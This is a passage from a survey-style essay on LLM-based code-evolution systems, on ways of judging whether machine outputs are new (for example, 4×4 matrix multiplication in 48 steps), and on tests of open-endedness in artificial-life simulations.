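*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two simpler methods on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for model calls. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, adds a random selection of those that ran successfully to the prompt for the next batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither of these simpler methods uses the programs' scores until it picks the best one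 at the end.

| Result compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and lost on the other five. Sequential sampling matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so luck could have changed several of these outcomes.

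The second result is more informative, but sequential sampling still involves some evolution, since later programs build on earlier ones. It leaves out the choice of parents by score, which seems to have added little at this budget.

Changing the problem made a larger difference than changing the method. One of the nine problems is an inequality from Fourier analysis for which lower values are better. The best published value was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reduced it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves so that it was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. Rewriting the problem lowered the value by a further 0.0039, about twenty times the earlier reduction.

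Assumpção and colleagues give more credit to evolution. Their system, CodeEvolve, keeps several islands, each with its own MAP-Elites archive. To refine a good program, it picks a parent with probability proportional to 1/rank. In a population of four, that gives chances of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, a much stronger preference for the best than Baker's rank selection. It also puts the parent's recent ancestors into the prompt. At other times it picks a parent at random and has a model rewrite the prompt itself, and it does this more often when progress stalls. In a comparison with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of nine problems using the same models and budgets. Assumpção and colleagues also ran ablations, switching off parts of the system to see what each one does. They found that no single component was enough and that the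 combination gave the strongest results.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. CodeEvolve's matched comparison was with other evolutionary systems, so it shows that some loops are better than others, but not whether a loop is better than repeated sampling. The nine problems were also different, and most involved packing shapes. Three other differences could also matter.

With a large budget, small improvements can accumulate over a long run, whereas repeated answers to one prompt should eventually stop yielding anything new. The 11-dimensional kissing problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, but none of the three methods run on a $20 budget got beyond 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, but it also had more expert knowledge to work with, so the gap can't be attributed to budget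 alone.

A strong model may write a good program at the first attempt, leaving little for evolution to improve. Gideoni and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Pro for the simple methods, while ShinkaEvolve divided its calls between that model and two cheaper ones. CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems using a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Evolution may matter more for models like this, but it can't make up for every weakness. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published bound for a few dollars with a cheap model, though the same model never reached the most elaborate Nikodym constructions.

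ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square includes the best known result and suggestions about which arrangements and software to try. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced the system's published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained hardly any expert knowledge. If two systems are tested with different prompts, some of the difference that people credit to the search loop may come from the advice in the prompts.

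Records of individual runs suggest that much of the effort in current loops is wasted. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each from four evolutionary systems. The best program was typically only four to six steps from the starting program, so most iterations went into branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings. Edits that restructured the algorithm or added an external library were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

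Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard optimisation method and 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the entire run. On these problems, the loop was useful mostly for the program structure it found early, and the standard method could have done the later tuning with less computation.

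### Hypotheses instead of mutations

Another approach is to make the model work more like a scientist. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes a system in which an agent had to write down a hypothesis, predict a score, change the code, test it, and explain any difference between the prediction and the result. If this agent stopped making progress, a second agent, named after the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, started afresh. It had no record of past experiments, and its prompt challenged one of the usual assumptions.

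The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The resulting program outperformed STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets, with an average score of 0.842 against 0.803, and ran 11 times as fast. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1.

The search took about 2,100 calls to a language model. Smith contrasts this with the two million programs that FunSearch generated for a single mathematical construction, but the counts come from different problems, so they can't show which approach is more efficient. The calls also weren't comparable, because FunSearch used small models to write a few lines of code, while Smith's agent used an average of about 106,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per call.

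Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for the success, and found that it wasn't. He ran ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part of the method removed, ten times each for 15 iterations. He compared them with the best result to expect from 15 independent attempts by the same model. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent attempts. Three of the approaches compare as follows:

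| Approach | Average score on the benchmark used during the search | Best program's score on a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |
| Minimal loop | 0.890 | 0.874 |

The full method did worse than independent attempts on the first benchmark and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal loop did best, with a prompt that held little more than the problem, the testing interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. On the separate benchmark, which used real genomic data, all three scored about the same, though the score for independent attempts there was the best of 197 rather than of 15. The minimal loop's advantage came largely from fitting the benchmark it searched on.

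OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve produced programs that scored between 0.85 and 0.86 on the separate benchmark. A modified CodeEvolve run reached 0.882, the highest score in the study, but repeat runs scored lower.

Smith concludes that these agents sample and recombine what their models learned in training, while the evaluator selects, and that evolutionary systems are right to rely on this. He tested only one model, GLM-4.7, on one task, and a stronger model might make better use of its hypotheses.

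## How can one tell whether an output is new?

Even if Smith is right that language-model agents recombine what their models learned in training, the results may still be new. Someone who joins two familiar techniques for the first time has made something that didn't exist before. Whether an output counts as new depends on what we compare it with, and there are four different questions to ask:

1. Does it differ from earlier outputs of the same run?
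2. Does it differ from what the system had to begin with, including any training data?
3. Does it differ from everything people have published?
4. Does it differ in kind, or only in detail?

Whether an output is new can depend on what it is compared with. Koza's low-pass filter was new to the run that produced it, which had started from random circuits, but George Campbell had patented the same design in 1917.

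### New to the maker or new to history

Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. Koza's filter was new only in the first sense. When a language model writes the candidates, it is less clear who or what the maker is. A program may be new to the search run and still be close to something in the model's training data.

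Boden also describes three ways of producing a new idea, which help with the fourth question. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means working within an accepted set of rules to find out what they allow. Transformational creativity means changing a rule to make new ideas possible. Her example is Friedrich von Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, which required dropping chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms.

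She acknowledges that the line between exploring and transforming isn't sharp, because even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before. In evolutionary search, the encoding sets the rules. After the ST5 team ruled out forks in the wire, the search could not produce a forked antenna unless the engineers changed the encoding. The line is harder to draw for a system that evolves program code. Almost any procedure can be written as a program, so in a strict sense the system only ever explores.

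### Distance between outputs

Novelty search measures a candidate's novelty as its average distance from its nearest neighbours. Such measures can overrate noise. In black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, two pictures of random static differ at about 5,000 of the 10,000 pixels. A skull and a butterfly, each with ink on a fifth of the picture and no particular overlap, differ at about 3,200. By pixel-by-pixel distance, another picture of static is therefore more novel than the first butterfly. Measuring only the amount of ink would make all the static look alike, but it would also make the skull and the butterfly identical.

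For code, the simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one program into another. It can overstate or understate how differently two programs behave. Renaming every variable may change hundreds of characters without affecting what the program does, while replacing one "<" with ">" can make a program search for the worst solution instead of the best.

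*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is no clear notion of distance between programs. In the paper's system, a language model lists the concepts each program uses and arranges them in a tree, from general to specific. The system uses the tree to pick parent programs, favouring concepts it has rarely tried. Two programs that differ only in their variable names should get the same concepts. But the list depends on how well the model reads the code, and a model may put an unfamiliar technique under the nearest familiar concept.

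### How badly a model predicts the output

Another approach is to fit a statistical model to past outputs and measure how surprising the new one is. If the model assigns it probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. An output with probability 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 scores 10.

Static also scores high on this measure. Each pixel is black or white with equal probability, so a picture of 10,000 pixels scores about 10,000 bits, and no model can lower that average however many such pictures it has seen. Important changes, however, can score low. For example, a report that described benzene in the usual language of the time, but with "ring" in place of "string", would have been almost entirely predictable from earlier chemistry papers.

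### Training data

The second question is hard to answer for a language model because outsiders can rarely search its training data. One way around this is to test the model on problems that people or other systems solved only after its training ended. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) collected 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. They then asked seven AI agents to solve 40 of them and write the proofs in a form that a computer could check.

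Dates alone were an unreliable filter. The published material for 55 of the 110 problems credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and Yao and colleagues treat a model from the same lineage as having in effect been exposed to the solution. They therefore also gave a stricter count for each model, excluding those problems and any solved before the model's training cutoff. The best agent, based on GPT-6.1-sol, solved 7 of the 40 problems without access to outside sources. Only 15 of the 40 passed the stricter filter for that model, and the agent solved 4 of them.

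With live web access, the same agent solved 27. Across all the agents, 167 of the 181 successes with web access came from attempts in which the agent had fetched a page with the known solution. For one problem posed by Paul Erdős, all 28 attempts without live web access failed. With access, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after the agent opened the problem's web page or its discussion forum. Without a log of what the agents read, a reader could mistake those 11 proofs for new results.

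### Searching the literature and patents

A literature search can show that a result is old, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that the result is new. Yao and colleagues accepted a problem into their collection only if they could find no earlier solution, and a second reviewer tried to overturn each new entry. Even so, when they rechecked an earlier version, they had to remove a problem whose answer was already in the literature. Old results are easy to miss if their authors used other terms or were working on a different problem.

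Patent examiners do a similar search and also ask whether the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. Boden mentions a three-dimensional silicon chip, designed by an AI program about 25 years before she wrote, that earned a patent under this rule. Because the rule depends on what is obvious to a person, it is easier for machines to satisfy. A program that mechanically tests a million routine variations may find one that no engineer would have thought obvious. A patent search also won't find a design that a company has used for years without publishing it.

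### Expert judgement

Experts can recognise an old idea in new notation, which none of the automatic measures does reliably. But this takes time, and Leleu and colleagues remark that judging the originality of machine-made algorithms often needs substantial expertise and collaboration.

Experts also make mistakes. When the chess program Deep Blue played a combination of moves that looked unlike a computer's, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, accused its makers of cheating. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. They saw that the claim was new but misjudged its value. Boden calls an idea creative only if it is both new and valuable, and she expects people to find the most fundamental changes the hardest to accept.

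### Language models as judges of interestingness

An expert can't judge every candidate in a long search. The search also needs more than novelty, because a computer can combine stored ideas in new ways forever and, as Boden points out, it is difficult to make most of the results interesting. *OMNI* (2023) proposed using a language model to judge what is interesting. It argued that nobody can write a formula for this, but that a model trained on a great deal of human writing has learned much of what people mean by "interesting".

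*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes how this works in a system that invents tasks for AI agents to learn:

1. A language model writes a new task, after seeing a small batch of related tasks from the archive.
2. The system looks up a fixed number of archived tasks that are most similar to the new one.
3. A model compares the new task with these and decides whether it is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile.

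The lookup is necessary because the whole archive doesn't fit in a prompt. The procedure imitates a researcher who has an idea and then checks the literature. Like a literature search, the lookup can miss an old task that is nearly identical but described differently, and then the judge can't take it into account.

The judge can also select poorly. The model that replaced Picbreeder's human visitors often published minor variations on one form. A model trained on human writing may also be biased against valuable new ideas, as Semmelweis's colleagues were against handwashing. This would be hard to test, because the test would need ideas whose value nobody yet recognises.

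### Who first multiplied 4×4 matrices in 48 steps?

Whether AlphaEvolve's figure of 48 multiplications was new in May 2025 depends on which matrices the method has to handle.

Shmuel Winograd published a trick in 1968 that already gives 48. For a row (x₁, x₂) and a column (y₁, y₂),

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

One of the last two products involves only the row and the other only the column, so one can compute each once and reuse it. With rows and columns of four numbers, each of the 16 entries needs two mixed products, and each of the four rows and four columns needs two more, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. But the identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, as it does for numbers. Matrices generally don't commute, so the trick can't be applied to blocks within a larger matrix.

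*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) traces the methods that do work on blocks. In 2022, Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to find one that uses 47 multiplications, but it works only in characteristic 2, arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Igor Kaporin published a method that uses 48 for complex numbers in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve was announced, so AlphaEvolve was not the first to reach 48, even among methods that work on blocks and for complex matrices.

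It could still have found a different method, and comparing the formulas on the page won't settle that. For any invertible matrices U, V and W,

AB = U · (U⁻¹AV)(V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹.

One can therefore transform A and B, use a known method to multiply the results, and transform the product back. Multiplying by the entries of U, V and W doesn't add to the count, because they are fixed in advance. So every known method has endless variants that look nothing like it. For 2×2 matrices, Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that all methods with seven multiplications are variants of Strassen's in this sense, so an unfamiliar-looking one is not new.

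Dumas and colleagues used this freedom to remove the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method. They noticed that a group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 of its products from two of them. They then looked for a change of basis that made both those two products and the four symmetries that generate the group rational. The resulting method works in any number system where one can divide by 2. By the strict test it is AlphaEvolve's algorithm in other coordinates, but it is an improvement in practice, because one complex multiplication normally takes three or four real ones.

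Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, turned the search for such a change into a general procedure. Each of the 48 multiplications corresponds to three 4×4 matrices, whose product is a matrix M. If some change of basis makes the whole method real, there must be a single invertible matrix S with

SM = M̄S for all 48 of the Ms, and SS̄ = I,

where the bar means replacing i with −i. For Kaporin's method no such S exists, so it has no real version. AlphaEvolve's method does have one, so the two can't be variants of each other. Moran and colleagues also proved that no change of basis gives AlphaEvolve's method whole-number coefficients, so the division by 2 can't be avoided that way.

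| Method | Multiplications | Works for | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | entries that commute | no |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | any entries | yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues, 2022 | 47 | characteristic 2 | yes |
| Kaporin, 2024 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48 | complex numbers | yes |
| Dumas and colleagues | 48 | wherever one can divide by 2 | yes |

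AlphaEvolve's algorithm was thus new, although its count of 48 multiplications was not. In Boden's terms, it is exploratory, because any method of this type solves a known system of 4,096 equations, and Kaporin and AlphaEvolve found different solutions. Researchers have continued to refine the result. Dumas and colleagues' main version needs 315 additions and other simple operations alongside the 48 multiplications, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the 315 to 204.

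### A Kakeya set in four dimensions

The aim in the second case is to make a Kakeya set, with its line in every direction, as small as possible on a four-dimensional grid with p positions per side, where p is a prime number. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a set with about

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points. Georgiev and colleagues report that the first two terms match the best construction in the literature and that the third may be a modest improvement. By size alone, this would look like a possible new record.

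They also had to read the construction closely because they were checking Deep Think's proof of the formula by hand. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise. AlphaEvolve's set turned out to be nearly the same as the published one. After trivial changes of variable, the two match exactly outside a three-dimensional subspace and are fairly similar inside it. That subspace contains only 1/p of the grid's points, so with p = 101 the sets agree on at least 99% of the grid.

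Georgiev and colleagues had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper with the published construction, and they regard the result as a great example of the system finding deep structure in number theory. But the language model may have been trained on the paper or on something based on it, so the answer to the second question is unknown. Ruling this out would require repeating the experiment with a model that was certainly not trained on either. As for the third and fourth questions, the construction differs from published work only in detail, and any gain is in terms that the earlier paper did not focus on.

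The case fits Georgiev and colleagues' view, in November 2025, that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results already within reach. They suggested using it to sort problems, labelling those it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard". Their judgement applies to that tool, which searches for constructions rather than proofs of statements about all cases. AI systems using other methods have since proved major theorems that had been open.

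Yao and colleagues collected 110 problems solved in 2026, including several long-standing conjectures. One is Sendov's conjecture, which Georgiev and colleagues had also tried with AlphaEvolve. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 14 of the 34 problems solved by the end of June and for 41 of the 76 solved between July and September.

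## How can one tell whether a system keeps producing novelty?

A system can produce an output that is new by every test in the previous section and then repeat itself forever. To call a system open-ended, we need to define what it should keep producing and then find evidence from the whole run that it does.

### New kinds of what?

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and other media, mostly define open-ended evolution by its hallmarks. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable agreement on these hallmarks, chiefly a continuing supply of adaptive novelty and continuing growth in complexity. Researchers agree less on what produces them. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) sorts open-ended evolution into types. Type 1 is the continuing production of interesting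 new kinds of entities and interactions. The other types cover improvements in the ability to evolve, major transitions such as the step from single cells to multicellular bodies, and the evolution of meaning.

These categories don't specify how different something must be to count as a new kind. In *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), Taylor compares each novelty with an observer's initial description of the system, called the model, and with the general concepts behind that model.

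| Kind of novelty | What it requires | Example among virtual creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | new values or combinations within the model | limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | a changed model, using the same concepts | legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | a new concept | flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

Each kind of novelty has a matching kind of open-endedness, in which the system keeps producing adaptive novelties of that kind. Taylor adapted the scheme from Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues, who did not count exploratory novelty as open-endedness. Taylor does count it, because even a fixed space of possibilities can be too large to exhaust. For example, the 200-bit robot plans in the first section have about 10⁶⁰ possible versions. A computer that had tested a billion of them a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than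 10²⁷.

How a novelty is classified depends on who wrote the model. If the observer's model already allowed for flight, the first flying creature would be an exploratory novelty.

### A definition based on prediction

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict the system's outputs. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

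- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

If a system keeps producing novelty, an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later, and one who keeps learning will always predict better than one who stopped earlier.

White noise fails the novelty condition. If the outputs are coin flips, the observer can gradually learn how often the coin lands heads, but after that every flip is equally hard to predict. Hughes and colleagues also consider a television that someone keeps switching to a random channel. Each switch may bring a surprise, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it fails the learnability condition.

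A repeating pattern such as ABCABC also stops producing novelty, because after a few cycles the observer predicts every later letter correctly.

A growing body of mathematics can meet both conditions. Suppose every paper builds on all the earlier ones, and a reader who has read the first t papers predicts paper T with an error of ℓ(t, T) = T − t. Someone who has read the first 10 papers then has an error of 10 on paper 20 and 20 on paper 30. If they read five more, their error on paper 20 falls to 5. In real mathematics, many papers don't help predict a given later one, and a single such paper breaks the strict learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version, which requires only that seeing more outputs is unlikely to increase the error.

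However, a random walk gives the same formula. If a point moves one step left or right at random each second, the best forecast at time t of its position at time T is its position at t, and the average squared error of that forecast is T − t. By this measure of error, the point is as open-ended as the idealised mathematics. The definition lets the observer decide what is interesting by choosing the error measure, so it excludes the random walk only if the observer cares about something other than the point's position.

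Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer knows. Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts because its successive versions kept surprising them and they could learn from its play. An observer who already knew perfect play would find none of it novel, and an average player would at some point stop learning from it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) uses a similar definition but places existing AI systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

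### Counting how long components last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard took a more practical approach in the early 1990s. Their evolutionary activity statistics count how long the components of a system last, on the assumption that useful ones tend to persist. The components can be genes, whole genotypes or species. Since luck also preserves things, Bedau and colleagues later added a "neutral shadow", a parallel run in which selection is random. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), sets out a refined version:

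1. Choose the components, and record which are present at regular snapshots.
2. Run a shadow population alongside the real one. Whenever an individual is born or dies in the real run, pick a shadow individual at random to reproduce or die. Use the same mutation rate in both.
3. At each snapshot, add 1 to a component's score if it is present only in the real run, subtract 1 if it is present only in the shadow, and otherwise leave the score alone.
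4. Reset the shadow to a copy of the real population and continue.

The running score is the component's adaptive activity, which counts only while the component is present in the real run. Here is an invented example with four genes and five snapshots, where 1 means that the gene is present:

| Gene | Real run | Shadow | Raw activity | Adaptive activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 | 5 | 3 |
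| B | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 1 | 3 | −1 |

Raw activity is the number of snapshots in which the real run contains the gene, so A and B tie. But B survives equally well under random selection, so it has no adaptive activity. D gets −1 because it had vanished from the real run by the second snapshot but was still in the shadow run. A common mutation later restored it in both.

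The total raw activity is 15, the total adaptive activity is 4, and the median adaptive activity is 1. New activity covers only genes that have just proved useful. A gene counts as significant once its adaptive activity exceeds the size of the most negative score, here 1. C passes that threshold at the fifth snapshot, when its activity rises from 1 to 2. New activity is therefore 2 divided by the number of genes present, 4, which gives 0.5.

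Channon classifies a system's evolution as unbounded if its total and median adaptive activity grow without limit and its new activity stays positive. All three conditions are needed. For example, if the same four genes persisted for ten more snapshots, total raw activity would rise from 15 to 55. A's adaptive activity would probably rise too, because the shadow would keep losing A. But new activity would be zero because no new genes had appeared.

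The test uses the median because one very persistent gene can raise the mean forever. But Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues point out in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019) that the median will also keep rising if selection preserves just over half the components unchanged. The other components could then supply enough new activity for the system to pass, even if their own adaptive success never accumulated.

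### Which systems pass?

Channon's full test has five steps. The first is a quick check of raw activity, the second adds the shadow, and the third applies the three conditions above. The last two examine whether diversity and complexity keep growing as the system gets more resources, and at what rate. Results for the first three steps include:

| System | Total raw activity | After adjustment for the shadow |
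|---|---|---|
| Fossil record | unbounded | no shadow run possible |
| Evita and Bugs, two early artificial worlds | no strong upward trend | — |
| Pichler's computational ecosystem | unbounded | not shown to be unbounded |
| Geb, a world of evolving agents | unbounded | unbounded, with continuing new activity |
| ToLSim, a simulation of emerging species | unbounded in 8 of 20 runs | bounded in all 20, with almost no new activity |

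For fossils, Bedau and colleagues assumed that a family successful enough to leave a fossil record had persisted because it was well adapted.

Subtracting the shadow made a large difference in ToLSim, a simulation whose agents move around a grid, eat one another and reproduce by copying themselves, often with mutations. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) treated each value of an inherited trait, such as a speed of 3, as a gene. They ran the simulation 20 times for two million steps each. Raw activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the shadow, total and median activity tended to fall below zero. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection preserves more variety than the simulation's own selection does, which would give many genes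 a negative score, as with D.

Geb is the only artificial system that Channon lists as meeting the three conditions. He reported this result in *Unbounded evolutionary dynamics in a system of agents* (Channon, 2006), after revising the test. He also created Geb, so confirmation by another group would make the result more convincing. He says that directly observing what has evolved in Geb soon becomes impractical, so it is hard to check whether the statistics correspond to anything we would recognise as new.

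The test has some independent support. Andrew Stout and Lee Spector tried to get unlifelike systems to pass it, using random drift, fixed fitness functions, and fitness functions that changed at regular intervals, but none did. They considered the component-by-component comparison with the shadow particularly important for rejecting these systems.

### Four hallmarks instead of one verdict

Building a shadow requires finding every point at which selection acts, which can be difficult. Dolson and colleagues therefore use a simpler filter in MODES, their set of measures for evolving systems. They wait a fixed number of generations and keep only the components that still have descendants. They then calculate four quantities:

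- **Change** is the number of surviving components that weren't among the survivors at the previous time point.
- **Novelty** is the number that have never been among the survivors before.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of useful sites in any surviving genotype. A site is useful if disabling it lowers fitness.
- **Ecology** is the diversity of the survivors, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share of the surviving population.

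Suppose the survivors were A and B last time and are now B, C and D, with shares of a quarter, a half and a quarter. Change is 2, because C and D were not among the last survivors. If D had survived at some earlier time, novelty would be 1, because only C would be new. Ecology is 1.5 bits, the Shannon entropy of the shares. If the three genotypes have 9, 12 and 10 useful sites, complexity is 12, the highest of the three counts.

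Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on a simple problem with 20-bit genotypes and found that the hallmarks don't always increase together. Fitness sharing, which lowers the score of candidates that resemble others, increased change and ecology but not novelty, apparently because the population was cycling through genotypes it had already visited. A higher mutation rate was the only setting that still reliably produced novelty at the end of the runs, but it reduced complexity.

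They also tested Avida, in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete for space. When programs had no task except copying themselves, complexity rose quickly and then fell, probably because shorter programs copy faster. When programs could earn extra computing time by performing logical operations, complexity kept rising throughout the runs. Ecology stayed low in both environments, and novelty gradually declined. A single verdict on whether Avida is open-ended would hide these differences.

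The filter is easier to apply than a shadow, but it is weaker at excluding lineages that persist by chance. In a population of 200 with no selection, one individual's descendants eventually take over by luck, typically in about 400 generations. Dolson and colleagues waited only 200 generations for a population of that size, so some neutral lineages could pass the filter. Channon objects that persistence alone can't show that a component is adaptive. Dolson and colleagues accept that their filter leaves in some effects of chance, and suggest that using both methods in turn may be worthwhile.

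### An image model as the observer

MODES and activity statistics both need a list of components. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, avoid this by judging a simulation from pictures of it. Their system, ASAL, saves pictures as the simulation runs and gives them to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns the picture at time T into a list of numbers, z_T, in such a way that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. The score is

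average over T of max (z_T · z_T′), taken over all earlier times T′ < T.

The score is the similarity between each picture and the earlier picture most like it, so a lower score means more novelty. If every list has length 1, a simulation that freezes or exactly repeats its earlier pictures will score 1 on every picture from then on. The calculation resembles novelty search with a single nearest neighbour, except that it compares a simulation with its own past.

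Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known member, scored in the top 5%. This is reassuring for a measure meant to reflect human interest, although the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. The evidence for using CLIP in place of a human judge comes mainly from a different task, finding a varied set of simulations. Using CLIP produced more variety than comparing pixels, but the researchers judged the variety by eye.

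### Variation at many timescales

Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, criticise image models as black boxes and offer an explicit formula instead. The calculation has three stages:

1. At each moment, measure how differently the parts of the system are behaving, averaged over pairs of parts. Call this h(t). If half the particles are still and half are moving in the same direction at speed 1, two particles picked at random differ by 1 half of the time, so h = 0.5.
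2. Smooth h over time windows of length r to get a new curve, h_r.
3. Measure how much the curve changes as the window grows, relative to its own size, and average over window lengths.

In symbols, multi-scale path divergence is the average over r of

‖∂h_r/∂log r‖² / (‖h_r‖² + η²),

where η is a small constant that stops near-zero curves from producing huge scores. The particles in the first stage score zero if half of them always stay still, because smoothing a constant doesn't change it. A high score requires the differences between parts to vary over time.

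A system can score above zero without continuing to produce novelty. For example, a system that alternates regularly between uniform and mixed behaviour repeats one cycle forever, but its score is above zero because smoothing flattens the alternation.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues used the measure as a fitness function for Flow-Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life in which the total amount of matter stays constant. The settings they found scored higher than random ones, which mainly shows that the search worked. They also found that when behaviour was more varied at a given moment, repeated runs continued from that state differed more from one another, and the same was true in cellular automata and a particle simulation. These results connect the score to how a system behaves, but don't show that the system would keep producing new kinds of behaviour.

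### Long cycles in networks of switches

In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) look for repeated patterns that are continually replaced by new ones. A random Boolean network is a set of on-off switches, each with a random rule that sets its next state from the states of a few others. Biologists use these networks as simple models of how genes regulate one another. An ordinary network always ends up repeating a cycle of states, which may represent a type of cell.

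The program records every state the network visits. When the network returns to an earlier state, an episode begins. Its cycle length k is the number of steps since the earlier visit, and its duration d is the number of steps until the network reaches a state it has never visited. After T steps,

Ω(T) = (1/T²) · Σ dₖ,

where dₖ stands for the product d × k of one episode and the sum runs over all episodes. Suppose a network first repeats a state at step 20 and then stays in a cycle of four states. At T = 100, Ω is 80 × 4/100², or 0.032. At T = 1,000 it has fallen to 0.0039, and it keeps falling towards zero. Pure noise also tends to zero, because it doesn't stay in any pattern for long.

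López-Díaz and colleagues show that Ω must tend to zero in any system with a fixed, finite number of states. With N switches, Ω(T) can be at most 2ᴺ/T. They ran their networks of 100 switches for a million steps, and at that size the limit has no practical effect until about 10³⁰ steps. They therefore present Ω as a measure of behaviour within a limited period. Over a limited period, however, Ω can give false positives. A counter that repeats a single cycle, returning to zero every 500,000 steps, would score 0.25 over a million steps.

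Ordinary networks scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally changed to a different set of rules did best when each switch had few inputs, but their advantage disappeared when the wiring was more uneven and the switches updated in a random order. Among one-dimensional cellular automata, Rule 54, which is known for complex local structures, had the highest average. Rule 110 is also known for them but scored lower than Rules 90 and 150, whose simple arithmetic makes the whole pattern repeat exactly after a long time. Ω therefore depends heavily on exact repetition, which complex behaviour may not produce within the run.

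### What a finite run can establish

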